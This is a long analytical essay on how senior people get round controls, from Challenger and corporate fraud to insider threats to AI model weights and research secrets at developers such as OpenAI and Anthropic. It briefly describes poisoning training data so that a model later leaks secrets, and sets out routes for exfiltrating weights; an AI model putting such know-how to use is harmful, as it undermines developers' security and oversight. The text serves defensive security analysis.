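Part of the problem was that past successes felt like stronger evidence of safety than they were. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been 38% (0.96 to the power of 24). The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared relying on past successes to playing Russian roulette.

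Vaughan's critics think she blames the managers too little. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that she had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who argued against the launch, said that managers had overruled a clear warning. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position against its engineers' views to accommodate a major customer. During the private discussion, a senior executive told the vice-president of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer.

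The two accounts are partly compatible. Years of accepting damaged O-rings help explain why the warning sounded weak to NASA, and the power of the customer and the executives helps explain why the engineers lost the argument. But the accounts imply different remedies. If the critics are right, the engineers needed a veto that their managers couldn't remove. A veto might not have helped on earlier flights if Vaughan is right, because the engineers themselves had agreed that the damage was acceptable. In that case, someone would have had to keep comparing each decision with the original design.

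The same thing could happen at an AI developer. Suppose the founder who wanted a copy of the model weights for a partner gets his exception, and the demonstration goes well. Three months later, a research lead asks for a similar copy and mentions the first one. After a year, the security team has a standard form for these requests and approves most of them within the hour. The rule that weights stay inside the secure system has more or less disappeared, even though nobody has overridden a control.

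The developer would also get worse feedback than NASA did. NASA's engineers could recover the boosters and measure the damage, but a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. Ten exports without a known theft are therefore even weaker evidence of safety than ten successful flights.

Challenger is only one case, and researchers studied it closely because it ended in disaster. Many organisations loosen a rule because experience shows that it was too strict, but those cases get less attention. Vaughan's account shows how a breach can become normal, but not how often that happens or how often it does harm.

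### When leaders set the deadline

None of the experiments or surveys above tested whether time pressure affects senior people differently. The cheating experiments used mostly young volunteers, and the municipal survey didn't separate managers from other staff. Senior managers were central to the Challenger decision, but one case can't show whether they responded to the schedule differently from their juniors.

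Leaders also often set the deadlines themselves. A chief executive can postpone a launch date that a junior engineer has to meet, though a rival might then go first. So a leader's main effect may be on how much pressure other people feel.

*Supervisor Bottom-Line Mentality, Performance Pressure, and Workplace Cheating* (Kamran, Azam and Atif, 2022) offers some support for the idea that time pressure makes people break rules. It studied employees in Pakistan and the United States at more than one point in time. Employees whose supervisors cared only about the bottom line felt more pressure to perform, and that pressure was associated with more cheating, such as misrepresenting their work. Pressure to hit a target isn't quite the same as being short of time, though a launch date is usually both a target and a time limit. A study of this kind also can't rule out other causes.

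The most detailed allegations about an AI developer concern OpenAI. In November 2026, Reuters reported that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken these concerns to top executives and the board, according to AsiaOne's version of the report, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

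The five complained mainly that too many people could see too much. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made the general point on X under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

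OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protecting itself, including against insiders. It said much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company's recent actions "show that programme doing its job".

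There are signs that OpenAI has changed its priorities. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. If that figure is right, it was a large commitment, made before Reuters published its report. On 2 November, OpenAI also announced that outside researchers would join a new security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

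Matching accounts from five anonymous people are reasonable evidence that staff raised concerns and that leaders heard them, but much weaker evidence about why the leaders acted as they did. Readers can't tell whether the five worked together, how senior they were or whether they had a grievance, and their accounts don't show how many of their colleagues thought security was adequate. Hindsight may also have affected their memories, since they spoke after OpenAI disclosed that someone had planted a recording device in its offices.

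Written records from the time are better evidence of what people thought. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives told them testing had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

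If that account is accurate, it's a direct example of a schedule taking priority over security concerns. But it isn't clear that anyone broke a rule. Executives are usually entitled to decide how much monitoring a test needs and how long it should take, so a leader who chooses speed may not need to skip a required step or deceive anyone.

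## What happens when nobody effectively oversees the leaders?

Leaders can also bypass controls that everyone else must still follow, which auditors call management override. Researchers have mostly studied it in company accounts, because listed companies must publish their accounts and regulators punish false reporting. Most of the evidence on poorly overseen leaders therefore concerns financial fraud.

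### How an override leaves a clean record

Suppose a company records a sale only after the financial controller, who runs the accounting department, has checked the signed contract. On the last day of the quarter, profits are $2 million short of what the company promised investors. The finance chief tells the controller to record a sale that the customer hasn't signed yet, and says the contract will arrive on Monday. She reports to him, and the contract may arrive when he says it will, so she ticks the box confirming that she has seen it.

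The control existed and worked for every other sale that quarter. Anyone who later reads the ledger will find an ordinary entry with the right approval. *Auditors Responsibility to Consider Fraud*, a manual from Kenya's accountancy institute (ICPAK), says override affects controls that "otherwise may appear to be operating effectively". The controller now also has a reason to keep quiet, because she has signed a false statement.

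Tobore asserts that fear of retaliation stops most subordinates from challenging powerful people, but he doesn't test the claim in his review. Fear may not be the main reason they stay silent. The controller might trust the finance chief, or think such decisions are the finance chief's to make. Either way, the authority gradient, the difference in rank that makes a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one, works in the finance chief's favour.

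Overriding approvers can be hard to tell apart from persuading them. If the founder who wanted a copy of the model weights had ordered both approvers to agree without considering his request, the log would have looked much the same as if he had persuaded them.

### Why auditors presume the risk

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes rules that many countries adopt. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees. Managers can often alter records, present false information or override the controls meant to stop junior colleagues from committing similar fraud.

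Auditors must therefore treat override as a significant risk at every company they audit, even if they have no reason to suspect anyone. The auditing website Ciferi notes that this rule predates the revision. The rule makes sense because auditors can't know in advance which managers would override a control, or how. Their usual tests of controls are also little help, since a control can pass the test and still fail on the one occasion when the finance chief overrides it.

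The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of listed companies in the United States. Its *AS 2401* has a separate section on responding to override, and its *Fraud Risk Resources* says auditors must examine journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts. The IAASB also requires auditors to look back at managers' past estimates. If customers have failed to pay far more often than managers predicted, the managers may have been making the company's finances look better than they were. In older wording, the PCAOB told audit teams discussing how fraud might happen to set aside any belief that management was honest.

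The presumption is a precaution, so it isn't evidence that override is common. An AI developer could take a similar precaution by having a reviewer check the founder's access every month, so that nobody has to accuse the founder of anything to prompt a check.

### John Deutch's home computers

John Deutch ran the CIA from May 1995 to December 1996. Days after he stepped down, a technician checking the government-owned computers at his home in Maryland found classified documents on a machine approved only for unclassified work. Deutch had used the machine's modem to go online.

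In a report published in February 2000, the CIA's inspector general found that Deutch had written large amounts of highly classified material on such computers. He had known the rule and the danger of using machines connected to the internet. The inspector general found no clear evidence that anyone had stolen the files, but couldn't rule it out. Deutch admitted that he had been wrong to use the computers this way and said he had always meant to protect the information.

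The agency then handled the inquiry unusually. Its executive director, Nora Slatkin, and its general counsel, Michael O'Neil, had both come to the CIA under Deutch. The inspector general concluded that their actions had the effect of delaying a prompt and thorough investigation, without alleging that they meant to protect him. Security investigators never formally interviewed Deutch. The CIA didn't report a possible crime to the Justice Department until March 1998, 15 months after the discovery, and Deutch kept his CIA clearances until August 1999.

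George Tenet, Deutch's former deputy and successor, denied that there was a cover-up. The inspector general thought Tenet should have involved himself more forcefully. The Justice Department declined to prosecute in 1999 but later reopened the matter, and President Clinton pardoned Deutch in January 2001.

Deutch had already left the CIA by the time of the inquiry, so he couldn't have dismissed anyone. But his standing, and the loyalty or awkwardness of people who had worked for him, seem to have lasted after his authority ended. The CIA had plenty of formal oversight, including its own inspector general and two committees of Congress, but this did little good for more than a year, while the officials who knew most about the problem kept it largely to themselves.

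### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber's data security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan testified to it under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, he learned of another breach. Two hackers had copied data on about 57 million users and drivers, including roughly 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and they wanted money.

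Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws and normally paid no more than $10,000. This made the extortion payment look like a legitimate reward. The hackers also signed confidentiality agreements falsely stating that they hadn't taken or stored any data.

Prosecutors showed that Sullivan kept working with the lawyers handling the FTC's inquiry, including Uber's general counsel, without mentioning the new breach. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017 and asked about the incident, Sullivan removed from a draft summary the fact that the hackers had taken personal data. But an outside law firm that Uber's board had hired to investigate the security team's activities uncovered the breach. Uber dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach publicly in November 2017.

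In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. His lawyers had argued that he protected users by identifying the hackers and getting them to promise to destroy the data. They also argued that he had told others at Uber about the breach and that the legal department was responsible for deciding whether to disclose it. Trial evidence indicated that Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, knew about the breach and supported the payment, but prosecutors never charged him.

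Sullivan, like Peter Williams at Trenchant, was in charge of the people who would normally have investigated what he wanted to hide, which in his case was a suspicious payment to hackers. His boss apparently did not object to the payment.

Deutch's files and Uber's breach both came to light around a change of leader. A departing director returns his equipment, and a new chief executive asks what happened before they arrived. A company whose founder stays for 20 years has few such opportunities to discover problems. These two cases only suggest this pattern, though, and we know about them only because someone found out.

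### How often top executives are involved

For *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2010), Beasley, Carcello and colleagues read 1,759 enforcement releases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued between 1998 and 2007. COSO, a group of five US accounting and finance associations, sponsored the study. The researchers found 347 companies where the SEC alleged that someone had deliberately falsified the accounts. The SEC named individuals in 342 of these cases.

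| Person named by the SEC | Number of companies | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 246 | 72% |
| Finance chief | 222 | 65% |
| Either or both of these | 305 | 89% |
| Controller | 115 | 34% |
| Lower-level staff | 80 | 23% |

These figures imply that the SEC named both the chief executive and the finance chief at 163 companies, or nearly half. At those companies, a rule requiring the two to approve each other's decisions might not have helped much.

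The 89% figure is based on allegations, and most of the people named neither admitted nor denied guilt. The SEC may also prefer to pursue senior people, and it can't investigate every case. More importantly, the study covers only accounting fraud, and chief executives and finance chiefs are responsible for the accounts. It shows that regulators usually implicate a listed company's leaders when they allege that its accounts are fraudulent, but not that leaders usually commit fraud or that weak oversight causes it.

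The study does support the idea that overriding controls leaves a clean record. Nearly all of the companies had received an unqualified audit opinion on their last set of false accounts, meaning that the auditor accepted those accounts as fair. A few were also subject to a newer law that required auditors to assess the company's controls. The auditors judged those controls effective unless the company had already announced a correction to its accounts. These companies were too few to say much about the law.

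The ACFE asked fraud examiners for the main weakness behind each of their cases. They blamed missing controls for 33%, an override of existing controls for 19% and a lack of management review for 18%. The share blamed on overrides was 19% or 20% at every rank of fraudster, including executives.

So overriding controls isn't unique to leaders, at least as examiners use the phrase. A clerk who borrows a manager's password might count as overriding a control. Examiners also had to pick one main weakness for each case. For owners and executives, they chose "poor tone at the top" in another 20% of cases, which could include some leaders who made it clear that the rules didn't apply to them.

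The ACFE also reports that organisations with anti-fraud controls had lower losses and found frauds sooner. For instance, median losses were 50% lower at organisations that carried out surprise audits. This is a correlation, and organisations that pay for surprise audits probably take fraud more seriously in other ways.

### The frauds nobody finds

Both collections leave out undetected fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US audit firms. Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001, and about a fifth of large listed US companies. The collapse forced its other clients to find new auditors, while journalists, investors and the companies' own directors looked for similar fraud at those companies.

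The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light afterwards. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The share of fraud that normally comes to light is then:

share detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

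If 1% of other companies were found to have committed fraud, compared with 3% of former Andersen clients, only a third of frauds would normally come to light. The actual estimates depended on what the researchers counted.

| Type of misconduct | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 29% |
| Corrections to accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
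| All alleged securities fraud | 47% |
| Cases in SEC enforcement releases | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues rely mainly on the top two rows, where the new auditors had the most influence, and settle on a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They estimate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put detection at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven. Because the estimates changed this much between drafts, they are useful mainly as a rough guide.

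If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower than 33%. The more worrying assumption is that Andersen's clients were typical. If they were unusually fraudulent, the method would overstate how much fraud goes undetected elsewhere. On eight measures from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. But four of those measures count only misconduct that later came to light, and if Andersen was lax, its clients might have committed more fraud without being caught more often. The other four are more reassuring because they are based on suspicious patterns in the accounts.

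Suspicion might have led to more accusations as well as exposing more fraud. An auditor taking over a former Andersen client had good reason to correct anything doubtful and blame Andersen. All the misconduct in the study is alleged, and none of the measures establishes intent in court.

Even so, this is closer to causal evidence than a comparison of well-run and badly run companies would be, because Andersen's collapse was unexpected and no company chose it. It suggests that closer scrutiny exposes fraud that would otherwise stay hidden. It can't show whether scrutiny deters leaders from committing fraud, because the researchers deliberately counted only frauds that had already begun.

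Formal overseers aren't always the people who uncover misconduct. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees, journalists and industry regulators mattered more in detecting them than investors, auditors or the SEC.

### Experiments that varied monitoring

Deterrence is easier to study by changing the level of monitoring at random. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Daniel Nagin and colleagues did this at a US company whose call-centre staff asked people to pledge money to charities. Staff earned more if they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company phoned a sample of the supposed donors to check. During the experiment, it varied how many of the false reports it told each site about, which changed how closely staff seemed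 to be monitored.

When monitoring seemed weaker, a significant fraction of staff reported more false pledges, and those who thought the company treated them badly were more likely to do so. A substantial proportion didn't change their behavior. This is good causal evidence that monitoring affects some people's honesty. However, the participants were junior staff checked by their bosses, whereas a security team monitoring its chief executive is checking someone more senior.

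Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) is more relevant to leaders. It covers road projects that local officials ran with public money in about 600 Indonesian villages. Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would definitely examine their project, instead of the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers then dug up samples of the roads to estimate what the work had really cost. The share of spending that the engineers couldn't account for fell by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28%. Officials' relatives also got more of the jobs in the audited villages, so some of the corruption may have shifted to forms that auditors were less likely to object to.

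Brazil chose municipalities for audit by public lottery, so Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan could measure how audits affected mayors. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), they found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, mostly because officials came to expect legal consequences.

These causal results suggest that leaders respond when someone checks on them. But the auditors in Indonesia and Brazil worked for higher levels of government, so a village head or a mayor couldn't dismiss them. None of the three experiments tested whether leaders behave better when their own subordinates do the checking, which is the usual arrangement inside an AI developer.

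### Small companies and hand-picked boards

Badly overseen companies differ from others in ways that could explain their frauds. In COSO's earlier study, which covered 1987 to 1997, a quarter of the companies had no audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts), and most of the committees that did exist met about once a year, according to the Journal of Accountancy (1999). Weak boards may have contributed to the frauds, but the typical company also had only about $16 million in assets and was barely breaking even. A small company in trouble may have a weak board, an overworked accountant and a strong temptation to exaggerate its sales, and it is hard to say which of these matters most.

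Beasley and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing fraudulent companies with similar ones that the SEC hadn't accused. In the 1990s, the fraudulent companies had more managers on their boards. After US stock exchanges tightened their rules in 2000, that difference was no longer statistically significant. Audit committees at both kinds of company had about three members and met nearly four times a year.

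Counts of directors and meetings probably measure oversight poorly once the rules make every board look alike, so they are weak evidence that boards make little difference to fraud. Directors may also have less power than the rules suggest. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

Company size can't be the whole explanation. An estimated 10% of companies with more than $750 million in assets commit fraud each year. The ACFE found similar median losses at organisations with fewer than 100 staff ($126,000) and at those with 10,000 or more ($123,000), although a small firm would find that loss much harder to absorb.

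Leaders who intend to break rules may choose weak overseers, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Beasley and colleagues found that 26% of the fraudulent companies changed auditors between their last honest accounts and their last false ones, compared with 12% of the similar companies over the same period. Of the fraudulent companies' changes, 40% came in the period just before the fraud began. Some managers may have wanted a more lenient auditor. But some auditors may have resigned after noticing something odd, and some struggling companies may have wanted a cheaper one.

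The experiments avoid this problem, because neither the Indonesian villages nor the Brazilian mayors chose whether to face an audit. Correlations can also make oversight look less useful than it is, because a company that investigates its executives properly will find more misconduct.

If leaders choose weak overseers, requiring a company to add another director would achieve little where the founder picks that director. It would matter more who can appoint and dismiss the overseers, and whether the overseers can see records without asking the founder first.

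## How could a senior person expose model weights and research secrets?

Checks that discover a problem a year later are much less useful for leaks than for fraud. A company can correct false accounts once it finds them, but a developer can't recall a stolen copy of its model weights or make a rival forget a training method.

### A large file and a short idea

Weights are easier to guard than research secrets, partly because they are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would take nearly two days to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A developer can keep the weights on a few servers, limit how much data leaves those servers, and investigate any large transfer.

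Research secrets are much smaller than model weights. RAND, a US research organisation, calls them algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. One training method can exist as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its inventors' heads, and it can leak from any of them. Some of the most valuable insights can be described very briefly. Experts at a RAND workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, which underlies most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

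Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but the weights are only one model, which will go out of date. A stolen research insight can improve every model the recipient trains afterwards, provided they have enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years behind would need roughly eight times as much computing power to get the same result (three halvings in 24 months). Someone who handed over two years of methods could in principle erase that gap. A single method would usually help far less, and the rival might discover it independently within months.

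Seniority tends to bring more exposure to research secrets than to model weights. A chief executive rarely needs to open the weight file and may not have permission to. But leaders regularly learn about research insights, because research leads read results from several teams and executives attend presentations about what is working. A developer can protect the weights by removing someone's login, but the person will still know the secrets they have already learned.

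### Routes open to a senior person

Some senior people, such as the head of infrastructure or a research lead, can access model weights or research secrets themselves. Two-party authorisation and similar technical controls mainly guard against this direct access.

A leader without the technical rights to copy model weights can order someone else to copy them, like the founder who wanted the weights for a partner. A leader can expose research secrets in a similar way, but less conspicuously. An executive might ask a team to brief an investor on a new training method, and the team may not think of this as a leak, because deciding what to tell investors is part of an executive's job.

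Exceptions to security rules create a further danger, even when everyone means well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one route an attacker could use. If a developer lets an executive keep research documents on a personal laptop, a thief can steal them without getting past the company's main defences.

Outsiders can also recruit or coerce a senior person by offering money, appealing to their beliefs, starting a romantic relationship or making threats. Extortionists often persuade someone to do something small and slightly improper, then threaten to expose it. A leader who is used to exceptions might be easier to trap this way, since one more small favour would seem normal.

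Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe organisational leverage attacks, in which an adversary makes an investment or grant that looks innocent and later uses it to force access. These attacks work mainly through leaders, because a junior engineer can't give an investor access to the company's research. A chief executive whose company is short of cash could grant that access and sincerely believe she was saving the company.

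A senior person can also expose research secrets by leaving for a rival. California, where several leading developers are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people working for competitors, though companies can still sue over stolen trade secrets. A research lead will still remember which experiments failed, and may not know which parts of that knowledge her old employer considers secret. The experts RAND consulted thought even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

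### What RAND's levels ask about insiders

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 attack vectors and proposed five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. On 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published an extension covering insights, which keeps those 38 vectors and adds six. Five of the six involve people talking, leaving or being watched. For example, someone might draw a secret out of a researcher in friendly conversation at a conference, or read it over her shoulder on a train. The sixth involves tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

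The table lists the attackers each level is meant to stop and some of the measures against insiders that the 2026 report adds for research secrets. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing only with those who need to know; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
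| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Screening of new staff; spot checks; alerts for unusual behaviour; a list of who may enter each compartment |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; compulsory holidays; disclosure of risky relationships; searches on leaving secure areas |
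| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's resources | Clearance or equivalent vetting; no remote work; nobody working across the top compartments |

Insiders first appear among the attackers at level 3 of RAND's scale, so a developer that meets only level 2 can't claim to be protected from them. Some developers have adopted this scale. For example, the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to RAND's levels when recommending how well to protect different models. Readers need to know which level a developer has chosen to tell whether it covers insiders.

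RAND's example of a level 3 insider is a senior member of the research team. RAND groups that person with criminal gangs because stopping either takes a similar investment, though the measures differ.

The levels are based on expert judgment rather than tests against real thieves. Twenty specialists took part in the 2025 workshop that informed the insights report. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and the importance of insiders, but disagreed about expensive physical measures. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought these measures were essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money.

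Several of the measures would probably work less well on leaders. Alerts for unusual behaviour depend on knowing what is normal for each person, and a research lead may normally read documents from every team. Compulsory holidays are more promising, provided someone is able to make the founder take one. Deutch's files and Uber's breach both came to light around a change of leader, and a holiday during which someone else does the job briefly creates the same situation.

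RAND's scheme relies mainly on dividing information into compartments, and leaders are the hardest people to restrict in this way. By level 4, no single insider should be able to get a complete set of insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that the stricter rule at level 5 is particularly difficult to apply to AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. It is even harder to apply to a chief executive, who has to choose between projects.

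A developer could reduce this problem by giving leaders results without methods. A chief executive deciding whether to fund a new training technique needs to know that it halves training costs, but probably doesn't need to know how it works. A research lead often does, so this approach would work better for executives than for senior scientists.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is unusually explicit about which insiders the company chose to defend against. Its ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to protect the weights of models with certain dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping people make biological weapons. The attackers it covered included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees.

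Anthropic's policy classed insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, and as basic if they had no lasting or temporary access. Until May 2025, the ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

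Under these definitions, a recruiter with no access to the relevant systems was a basic insider, and the head of infrastructure was a sophisticated one. The standard covered only the first kind of insider, so it left out the employees most able to take the weights.

There is a reasonable case for that choice. A member of Anthropic's staff later argued publicly that, given models' capabilities at the time, the main worry was terrorists working alone or in small groups, and that security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat. Terrorists may well find it hard to recruit a senior insider, such as a head of infrastructure. The company also has its own reasons to limit and vet the people with access. If a developer can't yet stop its most trusted staff from stealing, it is better to admit this than to promise otherwise.

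But even a narrow exclusion for sophisticated insiders can make it unclear whether the standard covered some outside attacks, because outside attackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. If a criminal gang stole the login of someone with access to the weights, the theft might count as the work of a gang, which the standard covered, or of a sophisticated insider, which it didn't.

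The classes are based on technical access rather than authority, so they also fit founders and chief executives badly. A chief executive with no login might count as a sophisticated insider because she could request access and would surely get it. If so, the standard excluded nearly every senior insider. Otherwise, she was a basic insider like the recruiter, even though she could give orders to the people who controlled the weights.

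Although the standard excludes these people, Anthropic still planned some protection against them. In October 2024, it described the controls it planned for ASL-3, stressing that the descriptions weren't binding. It intended to remove lasting, high-privilege access to weights and grant temporary access only with a stated reason and another employee's approval. It also planned to monitor access, plant fake model weights to catch intruders, and restrict who could see training techniques. Anthropic said a council sponsored by its executive leadership would oversee the security programme. That sponsorship is a sensible way to secure a budget, but it makes the council a weak check on the executives.

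Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it since. The 2025 classes are best read as a record of what one developer was willing to promise at the time.

### Do cloud partners count?

In November 2025, a critic publicly argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights run in those companies' data centres. The critic reasoned that a senior executive at one of them could give a corporate espionage team physical access to the machines, and that a competent team could then extract the weights. He thought "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's own staff, not executives at the cloud companies.

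Two people at Anthropic gave different answers. A senior member of its security team said the ASL-3 protections extended to cloud environments and Anthropic had made no exceptions for the partners. The other said the threat was outside the policy's scope because of the May 2025 change. He read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, wherever they worked, and cited CISA's definition. He also doubted that executives at these companies would attempt this. The critic agreed it was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would think it worth trying within a year.

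The two disagreed most about what access meant. The policy's definition referred to access to systems that process weights, which could include many people in a data centre. The second Anthropic employee said he had taken it to mean authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why it was worded that way. He didn't think thousands of people at the partners had such access. The critic replied that this strengthened his objection, because a data-centre executive without authorised access to the weights would no longer be an excluded insider, so Anthropic would have to be protected against him.

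That reply seems to be a correct reading of the policy. Whether Anthropic breached it depends on how good the protection was, which outsiders can't easily check. Amazon, for instance, says it designed its cloud hardware so that even its most privileged staff can't reach customers' data, and an outside security firm that reviewed the design found no gaps in those claims. The critic answered that someone with unlimited physical access to a machine has historically been able to defeat most protections.

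The CISA definition supports the broader use of "insider", since a partner's employee can have authorised access. But it gives little guidance on whether the term includes an executive who has no access but could order someone else to use theirs. Anthropic's second respondent said he would push for clearer wording. It would be more useful to disclose how many people the exclusion covers at the developer and at each partner, since excluding 50 people is very different from excluding 3,000.

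### The known cases

The best-known case at an AI developer concerns Linwei Ding, who was a software engineer at Google, not an executive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. They later added charges of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven of those counts and seven of theft.

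The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, is much less settled. Prosecutors say that on about 28 September 2026 he hid a recording device behind a television in a conference room used by executives. Staff found the device two days later, and the FBI says a camera then filmed him checking behind the television (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had reported the device to the FBI and dismissed the employee (Lacsina, *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*).

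Alfozan faces one count under the federal Wiretap Act, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets. OpenAI couldn't recover or decrypt any files from the device's memory card, so it isn't known whether the device captured any conversations.

The possible link to a foreign state is also unproven. In October, prosecutors persuaded a judge to hold Alfozan in jail, partly by citing his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also said that a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he had booked the family's original flights for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused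 of bugging conference room*, 2026).

On 24 November, the same judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defence motion said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors objected that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over. The next day, they asked the court to revoke the release, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Alfozan's lawyer says he looks forward to defending the case.

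A third case involves someone much more senior, Anthony Levandowski, a founding member of Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. He left in January 2016 and started a self-driving lorry company, which Uber bought within months. Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded thousands of confidential files before he left. Uber settled in 2018 and said it didn't believe any of Waymo's secrets had reached its technology. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of stealing trade secrets, out of 33 in the indictment. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

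Levandowski's case combines direct access with a move to a rival, and shows how much discovery can depend on luck. Waymo said one important clue was an email on which a supplier had apparently copied it by mistake, with a drawing of an Uber circuit board attached. Without that email, Waymo might have found it much harder to connect the downloads to Uber.

Prosecutors have not alleged the theft of a frontier model's weights in any of these cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a theft could go unnoticed, and a developer that discovered one would have good reasons to keep quiet.

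### Executives as targets

If the allegations are true, a junior person targeted senior ones in the OpenAI case. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room. The FBI's affidavit says the company used it for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. An engineer normally knows the details of his own projects, but a recording of leadership meetings could reveal what several teams had found, which results the company believed and what it planned to do next.

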